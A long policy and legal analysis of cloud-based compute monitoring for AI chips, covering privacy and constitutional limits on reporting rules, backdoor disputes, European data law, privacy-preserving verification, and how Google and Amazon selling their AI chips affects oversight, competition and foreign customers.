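Identity checks collect personal data, such as the home addresses and ID numbers in Egan and Heim's scheme, and the main danger is that this data will be stolen. In 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed ID photos that about 70,000 users had submitted in disputes over their age. A company director who sends a passport to a cloud provider runs a similar risk, even if the company's model is harmless.

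Developers also have commercial secrets. The most valuable are a model's weights, design and training data, but metadata can reveal a company's plans too. A rival that knew a company had reserved 20,000 chips until March could guess roughly when its next model would come out. Cloud providers know about such reservations anyway, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build their own models, so their customers have already accepted part of this risk. Reports to the government would spread the information to officials and to anyone who hacks them.

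Some customers have no commercial secrets to protect but still don't want the state to know what they compute. A newspaper might rent chips to transcribe interviews with confidential sources, or a human-rights group might use them to search leaked documents.

The table shows how each kind of monitoring affects these interests.

| What somebody collects | Personal data | Commercial secrets | Freedom from state surveillance |
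|---|---|---|---|
| Identity records | Names, addresses and ID numbers | Names of investors | Shows who is computing |
| Billing records | Very little | Size and timing of big projects | Shows how much |
| Workload readings | Very little | Hints about a model's design and progress | Shows what type of job |
| Code, data and weights | Any personal data in the files | Everything | Shows what the job is for |

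### Lu's constitutional argument

In *Compute Monitoring* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, 2025), Lu argues that the US government could probably make providers report how much computing a customer uses, but not decrypt what the customer has encrypted. Customers could rely on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and providers on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak.

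Under the Fourth Amendment, officials normally need a warrant to intrude on privacy that a person actually expects and that society considers reasonable to expect. But under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976 and, in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), to the numbers a person dials, which the phone company needs to connect the call. Police still need a warrant to listen to the conversation.

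Cloud customers give their provider nearly everything, so a strict version of this doctrine would leave them with almost no protection. Lu thinks recent rulings favor more protection. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a suspect's phone-location records even though the phone company held them. People can hardly avoid carrying a phone, and it reveals their location without their doing anything. Lu argues that customers have an even stronger claim to privacy for encrypted training data, because they chose to encrypt it.

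Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a right to privacy, partly because it resembles writing in code or a foreign language, and neither has ever stopped the police from translating a document. His critics reply that translation takes only skill, which is not enough to decrypt a document because nobody can guess a modern encryption key. The reply is convincing when only the customer holds the key, but Lu acknowledges that courts have not settled the question for cloud data.

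The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government. A provider can therefore examine a customer's computing job for its own business reasons, but courts may treat it as a government agent if officials require the search. Lu compares this with federal law on images of child sexual abuse, which requires online companies to report such images if they find them but not to search for them. In 2020 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, therefore held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned users' files.

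Lu thinks the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have passed the same test, because providers would have had to report only the foreign training runs they knew about. This may be too generous. The proposal counted deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge, which comes close to requiring providers to check for such runs.

### How the argument applies to each kind of data

Customers know that providers count their chip-hours for billing, and providers need the count to run their business. Lu concludes that the Fourth Amendment probably doesn't protect these billing records. A free-speech challenge would probably fail too, because courts let the government require companies to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts, such as "this customer used 20,000 chips for 90 days," if the duty isn't too burdensome.

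The Constitution still limits how the government can collect the records. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city law that required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, because the owners had no chance to challenge a demand before complying. A law that let officials browse a cloud provider's customer list at will would have the same defect.

Courts may also reject very broad demands. In *3rd party doctrine*, a collection of posts on the news site Techdirt, Cushing reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi upheld the rejection of warrants for cell tower dumps, which collect data on every phone that connected to a tower. Chip-hours reveal much less than people's movements, so a court might more readily allow a demand for them.

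**Workload metadata.** Lu groups usage logs with billing records. This is reasonable for the network readings a provider already takes to keep its data centre running. But some experimental detectors need new equipment, such as a current probe on each power cable, that would be used only to find out what a machine is doing.

A probe that identifies AI training from its power draw works on the same principle as two technologies that US courts have ruled on. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal camera at a house to detect the heat from marijuana-growing lamps, and the Supreme Court ruled that this was a search. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a city's electricity utility was searching homes when its smart meters recorded power use every 15 minutes, though it found the search reasonable.

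Both rulings depended heavily on the special privacy of the home, so a company renting a rack in a data centre would have a much weaker case. The company would have a better argument if the law required providers to install probes specifically to learn what customers had hidden with encryption.

Lu's argument is strongest for customers' code, training data and weights. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether officials may open a file that only a company's software has examined. This would matter if officials opened a customer's files after software flagged a job as a suspicious training run and no employee checked it. The Sixth Circuit allowed officials to open the file in the Google case because a lower court had found the software reliable at matching files to known illegal images. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier raises false alarms, and even when it is right, it shows only that somebody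 is training a model, which is normally legal.

A provider could instead try to get customers' consent through its terms of service. Courts are divided on this too. A California court found that a Microsoft user had consented to scans of his cloud folders by accepting the company's terms. But in an earlier case about e-mail, the Sixth Circuit held that a provider's contractual right of access did not end its customers' expectation of privacy. Lu finds that AWS, Azure and Google Cloud don't tell customers in their terms that they will monitor content for the police, so accepting those terms may not amount to consent. A provider could add such a clause, though, and a customer who needed the chips might have little choice but to accept it.

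The free-speech objection is also stronger when a provider has to report an opinion. The 2024 proposal covered models that could help with hacking but didn't say how a provider should recognise one. Lu argues that a judgement about what a model might do is not a plain fact, so courts could apply stricter review to a duty to report it.

The Fourth Amendment may give little protection to the foreign customers these rules mainly target. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that it did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by American agents. A Shanghai company has a better claim if its data is on a server in Virginia, because the data is in the United States, but it would still have a much weaker claim than an American customer.

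### A new dispute over backdoors

A provider cannot read a properly sealed confidential-computing job even if a court orders it to. A government that wanted to see the contents would have to make providers build in a backdoor. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to write software to bypass the security of a gunman's iPhone. Apple objected, arguing in part that code is speech and the government could not force the company to write it. The FBI got into the phone another way, and the courts never settled the question.

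Lu makes a similar argument about laws that would require cloud providers to build in a backdoor. Courts have treated encryption source code as expression since the 1990s, and such a law would force a provider that promises customers it cannot see their data to write code that breaks the promise. The law would therefore probably have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Lu thinks a general backdoor would fail this test because it would expose every customer's data to find a few dangerous jobs, while determined customers could evade detection by splitting up their work or encrypting it themselves.

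Lu's argument about compelled speech is weaker than the one about searches. Courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and a decryption tool that nobody outside the company will read looks mostly functional. Since 1994, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act has required phone companies to build networks that police can tap, and no court appears to have struck it down as compelled speech. But the act does not require a phone company to decrypt messages when the company lacks the key, so it is milder than the backdoor requirement Lu has in mind.

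A backdoor into sealed machines would also give thieves another way to steal model weights, which governments want developers to protect.

Britain has already used its data-access agreement with the United States to support a decryption order against Apple, according to Daskal, a national-security lawyer. The US law that authorises such agreements bars them from creating new duties to decrypt.

### What a provider may tell the government

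Congress has given cloud customers some protection beyond the Constitution. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers companies that offer the public "computer storage or processing services", a description that fits chip rental well. Unless an exception applies, these companies may not voluntarily disclose a customer's content to anyone, or records about the customer to the government. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that the law also protects foreigners' data on American servers. A private lease of a whole data centre, like SpaceX's deal with Anthropic, might not be covered because SpaceX isn't offering that service to the public.

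Officials can still demand information that a provider may not volunteer. Various federal and state laws give police this power (Mir and Mackey, 2025, *How Cops Can Get Your Private Online Data*). Under the 1986 Act, a subpoena is enough to get a customer's name, address, payment details and session times. More detailed records, probably including chip-hours, require a court order based on specific facts. In practice, police need a warrant for content.

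A court can also forbid the provider from telling the customer about the demand. Kris (2026) points out in *Data Proxies for the Stored Communications Act* that customers who don't know about a demand cannot assert their legal rights, including the confidentiality of their communications with lawyers.

Suppose a provider in Virginia suspects that a customer with 5,000 chips is a front for a Chinese military laboratory. The provider can close the account and warn Nvidia or a rival cloud company, because the ban covers only sharing records with the government. But it can tell the Commerce Department only if an exception applies, for example if the customer has consented, if the report is necessary to protect the provider's own rights or property, or if someone's life is in danger. The provider might argue that false identity papers made it a victim of fraud, but cautious lawyers may advise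 it to wait for a subpoena, which officials won't send if they have never heard of the customer.

Providers could avoid this problem by requiring customers to agree in advance to reports on large training runs. The November 2026 rule on remote access also partly avoids it, because a data centre can tell its chip supplier about its customers, and the supplier can pass this information to the government when it applies for a licence.

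### The Cloud Security Act

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, proposed another solution in June when they introduced the *Cloud Security Act* (2026) in the US House. The bill would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole in Advanced AI Chip Export Controls* (2026), a statement from Gottheimer's office.

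The bill's official record lists the 1986 Act's sections on both customer records and content, so a provider could apparently hand over a customer's files as well as billing history.

In the same statement, Moolenaar said the bill would require providers to verify users' identities, which doesn't fit a voluntary scheme. He may have been thinking of Gottheimer's January draft, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026). That draft would have required providers to check foreign customers' identities and to inform intelligence agencies when a customer was associated with a "specified foreign entity".

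The June bill uses the same term as the January draft, which took it from the tax code. There it covers companies controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and apparently also citizens of those countries who are not US citizens or permanent residents. If the June bill keeps this definition, a Chinese doctoral student in Boston who rents eight GPUs could fall within it.

A voluntary system has a constitutional advantage because a provider acting on its own suspicions is less likely to count as a government agent. It would also help with the suspected front company in Virginia. But no judge would review those suspicions before the provider shared the customer's data, and the customer might never find out.

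"Misuse" is also hard to define when the rental itself is legal, as it may be when a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia. A nervous provider might report the company anyway. Congress could reduce the privacy risk by letting providers report only customers above a compute threshold, and use only account and billing records to do so.

The bill went to the House Judiciary Committee and appears to have made no further progress. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

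### Customers in Europe

American reporting rules could conflict with European law. Suppose a company in Lyon rents 10,000 chips from an American provider, which asks for the passport numbers of the company's two founders so that it can report them to the US government. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the founders' personal data, but not the number of chip-hours the company uses. The provider needs a lawful reason to collect the passport numbers, and a duty under American law does not count as a legal obligation under the GDPR. The provider would probably have to show that its legitimate interests outweighed the founders' privacy.

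Sending the data to the US government would be harder to justify. Under the GDPR, a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal-assistance treaty, though the provider may have another lawful ground for the transfer. A serious violation can cost a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has also required cloud providers to guard against foreign government access to non-personal data held in the EU if the access would conflict with European law.

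Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data from American technology companies wherever the companies store it. On 23 November 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told US diplomats to counter foreign concerns about the law, according to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns as Rubio directs diplomats to defend it* (2026).

The law does let providers resist some demands. CCIA (2018), a technology trade association, wrote before the law passed that a provider could do so if the customer wasn't American and disclosure would probably violate the law of a "qualifying" foreign government, meaning one that has signed an agreement with the United States. Australia has signed one, but Daskal reports that talks with the EU have stalled, so the Lyon company's provider could not use this exception.

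Allison and Triolo warned in 2024 that identity rules for cloud customers could give European privacy activists another reason to challenge the legal basis for transferring data to the United States. They also cite a report to President Macron in which French AI experts raised concerns about privacy and trade secrets. Their proposal that developers report to their own governments would avoid much of the conflict.

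### Collecting less

Governments could limit the loss of privacy by setting a high threshold for checks, as Egan and Heim propose. Providers could apply such a threshold now, and it would exempt almost every customer. But to catch customers who split a large job among many small accounts, a provider has to check accounts below the threshold. Egan and Heim suggest using private set intersection to compare customer lists, which would reduce the amount of data providers share. The cryptography is mature, and Google has used a form of it to warn people about leaked passwords.

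A rule could also limit reports to metadata. Lu favours this, and providers could do it today without weakening anyone's encryption. But regulators would learn less about what they most want to know. Lu describes a trade-off between information that is easy to measure and information that is closely related to the risk.

Providers could also delete detailed readings after a few weeks unless an investigation was under way. Nine readings a second from each of 20,000 chips add up to about 15.6 billion numbers a day, but providers need only the total chip-hours for billing, and they could keep that total for years. Deleting the readings is technically feasible, but investigators would lose evidence about suspicious jobs they discovered later.

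An independent organisation, rather than the provider, could hold customers' identity records and release a customer's file only when a court ordered it to. Escrow firms already hold software source code on similar terms, but no such organisation appears to exist for AI computing. Under a separate proposal by Kris, a customer would appoint an independent "data proxy" in its contract. The provider could ask a court for permission to tell the proxy about a secret demand, and the proxy could then defend the customer's interests. The arrangement would require a new law.

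Cryptographic proofs could eventually answer a regulator's question about a job without revealing the job. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations for each weight and each token, or fragment of text:

**training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens**

Training a model with a trillion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. A small program inside the sealed area could calculate this total and report only that it was below 10²⁶. The hardware would sign the answer together with a fingerprint of the program, so a regulator could check that nobody had swapped the program. The regulator would not learn the model's size or the amount of data.

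Current Nvidia chips can already sign statements about the software they are running, but nobody appears to sell a system that does this calculation for a frontier training run. The customer might also leave some chips out of the calculation, so the regulator would have to compare the number of chips in the signed statements with the number on the provider's bill.

A zero-knowledge proof would go further by proving mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else or relying on the chipmaker's hardware. These proofs are still far too slow for large models. Kaizen, a research system from 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million weights. A trillion-weight model is 100,000 times larger and takes many thousands of steps to train.

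### The privacy of owning chips

A company that owns its chips and keeps them in its own building avoids most of this monitoring, although its suppliers still know that the cluster exists. No cloud provider holds its usage logs, so police who want them generally have to approach the company itself, which can consult a lawyer.

Buying chips is an expensive way for an occasional user to get this privacy. At $30,000 each, eight H100s cost $240,000, before the server and electricity. Renting them for a week at $2.50 per chip-hour costs $3,360. A hospital that trains one small model a year on patient records would do better to rent confidential machines, as long as the provider doesn't have to build a backdoor into them.

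A frontier developer that keeps tens of thousands of chips busy all year may want to own them regardless of privacy, in which case it gets the extra privacy at no added cost. The developers that regulators most want to watch can therefore most easily avoid a cloud provider's monitoring.

Customers who own their chips also have to secure them. A hospital's server room is probably easier to break into than a large provider's data centre, so a hospital that buys chips to keep its data from the government may make its patients' records easier to steal.

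## What does cloud-only access do to competition and to foreign customers?

Cloud-only access lets one company decide who can use a chip, at what price and for how long. Rival AI developers have to rent from a competitor. Customers abroad have to trust that neither a foreign company nor its government will cut them off. Many large customers would rather own the hardware, which is one reason cloud-only chips are disappearing. Google began selling TPUs in 2026, and Amazon plans to sell Trainium from late 2027.

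### How Google came to sell its chips

In the autumn of 2025, The Information reported that Google was talking to Meta and big financial institutions about running TPUs in their own data centres. When Meta agreed to rent TPUs in February 2026, it was also discussing buying millions of them, according to SiliconANGLE. Google believed that selling TPUs could win it up to 10% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue within a few years.

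Pichai announced the change to investors on 29 April 2026 and gave commercial reasons for it in Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). He said that trading firms and some frontier AI laboratories wanted TPUs in their own buildings, and that supplying them would enlarge Google's market. An analyst asked how Google would price chips that earn such good returns when it rents them out. Pichai replied that Google also judged the sales by their return on capital, and that larger volumes would bring economies of scale and help it invest in the next generation.

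Google first counted TPU sales in its cloud revenue in the second quarter. By the third quarter, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, was calling them "a meaningful contributor" to growth (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). He added that Google's ordinary cloud platform still brought in the vast majority of revenue.

A Morgan Stanley analyst expects the sales to grow from 0.3 gigawatts of TPU systems in the second half of 2026 to 3.2 gigawatts in 2027. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* equates up to a million TPUs with "well over a gigawatt", so the 2027 figure might mean two to three million chips running outside Google's premises.

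### What Google gives up in each kind of sale

In September, Kurian described three ways Google makes money from TPUs, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Google rents them in its own cloud, sells them to customers with their own data centres, and supplies them to a cloud company it is setting up with the investment firm Blackstone. It has since added Oracle and the infrastructure company Crux AI as outlets.

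| Channel | Known customers or partners | Who screens the person using the chips | Who can measure use and cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's own cloud | More than 100 "significant" TPU customers | Google | Google |
| Another company's cloud | Blackstone venture, Oracle, Crux AI | The other company | The other company |
| Customer's own data centre | Anthropic and others | Google checks the buyer before delivery | The customer |

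When Google sells chips to Anthropic instead of renting them out through its cloud, it loses very little screening, because it already knows who Anthropic is. It does lose the ability to track chip-hours, see network traffic and shut off access. These are the abilities a buyer in Anthropic's position would most want Google to lose, because the two companies compete in AI.

When Google supplies chips to another cloud company, that company can still meter and disconnect each customer, but Google doesn't know who the customers are unless the company tells it. Blackstone plans to put $5 billion of equity into its joint venture with Google, which will be based in the United States and should have 500 megawatts running in 2027 (Blackstone, 2026). Google will provide software and services as well as chips, according to eWeek's *Google, Blackstone Plan $5B TPU Cloud Venture for AI Compute*, so it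 could negotiate some say over screening. Neither company appears to have said whether it did.

The way chips are financed can make it less clear who is responsible for checking customers. The Information reported in May that Google was talking to lenders about special-purpose companies that would buy TPUs and lease them out. The legal owner of the chips might then be a company with no engineers and no experience of checking cloud customers, and those checks might not happen unless the lease assigned them to someone else.

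Google keeps some leverage even over a customer that buys its hardware. Kurian stresses that Google sells complete systems, including compilers, system software and optical networking. Buyers probably need Google's help to keep these systems working well more than buyers of ordinary GPUs need Nvidia's. But this leverage takes effect slowly, and Google doesn't appear to have said whether the systems send it any usage data.

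### Amazon's slower move

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told shareholders in April 2026 that the company might well sell racks of its Trainium chips to others. *Amazon in Talks to Sell Custom AI Chips* (Curry, 2026) reports that Amazon was discussing possible sales in June, and that Peter DeSantis, who oversees its chips and AI models, said the company was always looking for ways to reach more customers. By the time of the second-quarter results, Jassy saw a "real chance" of selling the chips outside AWS, according to *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (Chen, 2026). On 29 October he said sales would start in late 2027.

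On the October call, Jassy said customers kept urging Amazon to offer Trainium outside AWS, according to 鲍 (2026) in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. He added that Amazon would book the revenue from a sale as soon as the chip left its inventory, but could earn more by renting out the same chip for five or six years. Ehsan (2026), in *Amazon Says It Will Start Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies*, points out that Amazon had spent $42.4 billion more cash than it generated over the previous 12 months, which makes early payment attractive.

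By the end of November Amazon had decided to sell complete systems first, and its engineers were testing Trainium in data centres that AWS hadn't built, according to TechSpot. Supply from TSMC will be the main limit. Jassy expects to review the split between sales and rentals roughly every year, so Amazon could cut back sales if rental customers needed the chips. Amazon has already promised those customers a lot of capacity, including up to five gigawatts for Anthropic and about two for OpenAI, the latter through AWS (Amazon, 2026).

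Neither company's public explanation mentions oversight. When Pichai and Jassy discussed what they would gain or lose by selling chips, they talked about revenue, returns and supply. Their staff may have considered misuse privately, and both companies still have to obey export law. But the oversight that came with cloud-only access seems to have been a by-product of business strategy. Once the strategy changed, neither company had a commercial reason to preserve that oversight, and no government had asked them to.

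### Does relying on the cloud entrench the largest companies?

A handful of companies dominate the rental of computing power. Synergy Research, a market-research firm, put Amazon's share of the world market at 29% in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft's at 20% and Google's at 13%. The same few companies still lead, though Google has since grown much faster than Amazon. Google's cloud revenue rose within a year from less than half of Amazon's to about two thirds, reaching $30.7 billion against $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Google's figure includes office software and TPU sales.

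Britain's Competition and Markets Authority finished an investigation of the cloud market in July 2025 and found that AWS and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of British spending on infrastructure services, with Google a distant third. Fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. The authority blamed technical barriers, fees for moving data out and Microsoft's software licensing, and it recommended considering special rules for AWS and Microsoft.

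Critics of cloud-based oversight worry that it would further strengthen AWS, Microsoft and Google. A government that relied on them to watch AI developers might become reluctant to break them up or to help smaller rivals. Officials could also start to see concentration as convenient, because three companies are easier to inspect than many.

**Switching costs.** Fees for moving data are small compared with the cost of a frontier training run. At roughly AWS's list price of 9 cents a gigabyte, copying out the trillion-weight model from the earlier example would cost $180. Ten petabytes of training data would cost about $500,000 at the 5-cent rate for large volumes. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act will also forbid providers from charging customers for switching.

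Rewriting software for a different chip is more of an obstacle. TechSpot reports that Reactor, an AI infrastructure start-up, took a couple of months to move one model to Trainium, with help from several Amazon employees and many AI agents. Reactor still does most of its work on Nvidia chips. Amazon has released software that lets programs written for PyTorch, the most popular AI framework, run on Trainium without a rewrite, though they may run more slowly.

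Cloud-only access makes it harder for developers to change cloud providers. Before 2026, a developer that had spent months adapting its software to TPUs could rent them only from Google, so leaving Google meant adapting the software again for different chips. That developer can now buy TPUs or, from 2027, rent them from Oracle, without adapting its software again. Anthropic is in a stronger position than most because it spreads its work over TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs, but few companies can afford the engineers to do that.

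Selling the chips also gives Nvidia more competition. Previously, a company that insisted on owning its hardware could not choose a TPU. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $89 billion in one quarter of 2026, while Amazon's whole chip business, including ordinary processors, was running at about $25 billion a year.

Nvidia's position limits how far TPUs will spread through smaller clouds. In May, executives at three neoclouds, CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, told The Information that they had no plans to adopt TPUs soon, and the Nebius executive said that 99% of the demand he saw was for Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia is also their main supplier, an important investor and sometimes their customer, which gives them another reason to stay with it. Google worked with a newer company, Fluidstack, to get TPUs to Anthropic outside Google's own cloud, and guaranteed billions of dollars of leases and debt.

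### Compliance costs for small clouds

A screening programme has fixed costs, such as lawyers, software and staff who can recognise a front company. If a basic programme cost $500,000 a year, it would take 5% of the revenue of a cloud company with annual revenue of $10 million, while AWS takes in $500,000 in about 90 seconds. A rule that covered every provider, as the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have done, could therefore push small clouds to sell their businesses or become resellers for large ones.

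A compute threshold would remove most of this burden. At 40% utilisation, a provider needs about 8,000 H100s to perform 10²⁶ operations in a year, so a government could exempt providers with fewer chips from checks meant for runs of that size. The government would still have to deal with customers who split their work among exempt providers.

A rule's threshold has to match its purpose. The November 2026 rule on remote access aims to limit Chinese access to chips, and its threshold is equivalent to only about 760 H100s. An overseas operator with 1,000 H100s has to find out where its customers are based, even though it could not host a frontier training run in a reasonable time. Nvidia's new tracking requirement is also uneven, because it applies to foreign neoclouds but not to the big American clouds they compete with.

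### Renting from a competitor

Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent chips to AI developers they compete with, and they already get hints of those rivals' plans from billing records. If they monitored usage in more detail for oversight, they would learn more about the rivals' progress.

These companies also own stakes in some of their customers. Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic, which has reportedly pledged to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff published a study of those two partnerships and of Microsoft's with OpenAI. They found that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud, and that the investors gained consultation rights and access to sensitive technical and business information. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch cloud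 providers and for others to get computing power, but did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Britain's competition authority had decided in 2024 that neither Google's nor Amazon's investment in Anthropic qualified for a merger investigation.

If Google profits from Anthropic's success as a shareholder, it has less reason to sabotage Anthropic, but also less incentive to report a violation or stop a valuable training run. Google might treat a developer in which it owns no shares more strictly for the same conduct.

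A shortage of chips makes unfair treatment hard to prove. Google puts its own frontier research first when it allocates computing power, and Pichai told investors in April that cloud revenue would have been higher if Google could have met demand. A customer who asks for 20,000 chips and gets 5,000 cannot easily tell whether Google had too few, doubted the customer's identity or wanted to slow a competitor.

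The usual answer is to separate duties. The staff who monitor customers would not work for the provider's model or sales teams, the provider would log each time someone looked at a customer's records, and an outside auditor would check the logs. Amazon accepted a comparable restriction in 2022. After the European Commission objected to its practices, it promised not to use independent sellers' non-public data to benefit its own competing retail business.

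Open access terms would deal with refusals by requiring a provider to publish its criteria for renting out large clusters, apply them to everyone, explain any refusal on security grounds and allow an appeal. American electricity regulation offers a precedent. In 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered power companies that owned transmission lines to carry competitors' electricity on the same terms as their own, and to separate the staff who ran the lines from those who sold the power.

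That precedent is only partly encouraging. By 1999 the commission had concluded that the companies still had opportunities to discriminate, and it urged them to hand their lines to independent operators. A cloud company could excuse unequal treatment even more easily, because computing clusters differ from each other far more than megawatts do. Separation would probably work well for protecting records, where an auditor can see who opened a file, and less well for allocating scarce chips. A regulator would be more credible than a competitor in making the most serious decisions, such as refusing a frontier developer on safety grounds.

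### Nayara Energy loses its e-mail

A more basic worry for foreign customers is that a provider might stop serving them altogether. Nayara Energy, an Indian company partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, runs a refinery with about 8% of India's refining capacity. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and four days later Microsoft suspended the company's access to services including Outlook e-mail and Teams.

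Nayara operates in India, where EU sanctions are not law, and the United States had not sanctioned it. Microsoft does business in Europe, so it had its own legal risks. Nayara said it had lost access to its own data and to products it had fully paid for, and asked the Delhi High Court to intervene. Microsoft restored the services before the court ruled, within about a week of the petition becoming public, or sooner by some accounts.

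The dispute concerned office software and lasted only days, so it is not direct evidence about AI chips. But a company that rented its accelerators from Microsoft would have been exposed to the same decision, which could have stopped a training run or a customer service along with the e-mail. Accelerators in Nayara's own building would have kept running.

The same power to cut off customers that alarmed Indian officials allowed Microsoft to act against an Israeli intelligence unit two months later. A provider cannot promise foreign customers that it will never cut them off and also promise its own government that it will cut off anyone dangerous. It can only limit the grounds on which it will cut customers off. In April 2025, Microsoft promised to fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to arrange for European partners to keep them running if it lost.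 That promise makes a hasty cut-off less likely, but it wouldn't help a customer that Microsoft had suspended on its own initiative.

### Nationally owned computing power

Governments increasingly want computing power that no foreigner can take away, which they call sovereign compute. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) distinguish between having data centres on a country's territory, having domestic companies own them, and having domestic suppliers make the chips. Most governments can manage the first, some the second, and hardly any the third.

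The European Union plans up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and has proposed a €20 billion fund to help pay for them. Amazon opened a European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026. European residents run it, and Amazon says it can keep operating if cut off from the rest of the world. It gives European customers local control, but they still depend on an American company because Amazon owns it.

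This demand is one cause of the shift from renting chips to selling them. A government that doesn't trust American clouds may still want American chips. When DeSantis discussed selling Trainium in June, he pointed to growing demand outside the United States for locally run computing power, according to ServerNews' *Amazon начала переговоры о продаже своих ИИ-ускорителей Trainium сторонним ЦОД* (2026).

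Owning those chips doesn't end the dependence, but it greatly slows the effect of a cut-off, which would reach a cloud tenant within minutes. Suppose a government owns 2,000 accelerators, 5% of them fail each year, and the United States blocks all replacements. After three years it would still have about 1,700 working chips. They would be out of date and short of software updates, but the government would have had three years to find another supplier.

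Sovereign compute also changes who oversees customers. An Indian or French provider can check identities, meter chip-hours and disconnect a customer as well as an American one can, and its own government can require it to. The American supplier and the US government can no longer observe customers directly, which matters if they think the other government is careless or would protect a national champion. Local authorities may be better than American ones at overseeing a domestic criminal or a reckless start-up, because they can read the company's records and visit its offices.

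### The Chinese alternative

If American companies offered only rented chips, or screened customers too intrusively, some customers might turn to Chinese suppliers. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would build a national AI system on Huawei's Ascend chips. Her office withdrew the statement a day later, after it attracted attention in Washington. The episode showed that a government with good access to American chips was at least willing to consider Chinese ones.

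Huawei has had few AI chips to spare for foreign customers. The head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, most of them for customers in China. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chips in 2026. Amazon alone installed more than 2.1 million AI chips in the 12 months before its April results, over half of them Trainium. Huawei's chips have generally been slower, so comparing the number of chips likely overstates its computing capacity.

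A shortage of Chinese chips makes it unlikely that many customers will leave American providers for now, particularly those that train frontier models. Customers that only run finished models can leave more easily, because they need fewer chips and can download capable Chinese models for free. When a customer moves to, for example, a cluster in Jakarta that Huawei supplied and a local company runs, the American provider can no longer screen it or record its usage.

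Relying on a Chinese supplier would also carry risks, since Beijing could withhold spare parts or order a Chinese cloud company to close an account, just as Washington could with American suppliers. But for a country that fears American sanctions in particular, a second supplier is useful insurance even if its chips are worse. The United States therefore has good reason to reserve cut-offs for serious cases and to explain them, since each arbitrary one makes a Chinese supplier look more attractive.

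### Does renting widen access?

Supporters of cloud access reply that renting has opened up AI development to people who could never buy the hardware. Renting is indeed cheaper for occasional users. If an H100 costs $30,000 to buy and $2.50 an hour to rent, buying breaks even after 12,000 hours, or 500 days of continuous use, before counting the server, electricity and staff. A laboratory that needs the chip 10% of the time would take almost 14 years to break even, and the chip would be worthless by then.

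Sharing also makes better use of scarce chips. If ten universities each need 100 chips for five weeks a year and buy their own, they will need 1,000 in total, and each chip will be idle about 90% of the time. A cloud provider could serve all ten universities with 100 chips if they booked different weeks.

The new sales are not aimed at customers like these. Amazon will start by selling whole systems, and its largest Trainium3 system has 144 chips. TechSpot cites an estimate of $20,000 to $25,000 a chip, so the chips in that system would cost around $3 million.

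India has tried to combine cheap access with local ownership. Its government subsidizes Indian researchers and start-ups that rent AI chips from approved private providers. By late 2025 the scheme offered more than 38,000 chips at an average of about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. The chips are mostly foreign, but many of their operators are Indian. A small developer there can rent chips without depending on an American cloud, and the providers know who their customers are.

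Small customers can rent chips even when the chips are also for sale, as they have done with Nvidia's for years. Cloud-only access would help them only if it left more chips to rent, and Ehsan does note that AWS cannot rent out a Trainium chip it has sold. But a company that can buy 100,000 chips can also reserve 100,000 in the cloud for several years, so a university looking for 100 chips has to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI whether those companies buy or rent. Jassy says that Amazon installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds and that customers take the capacity almost immediately.
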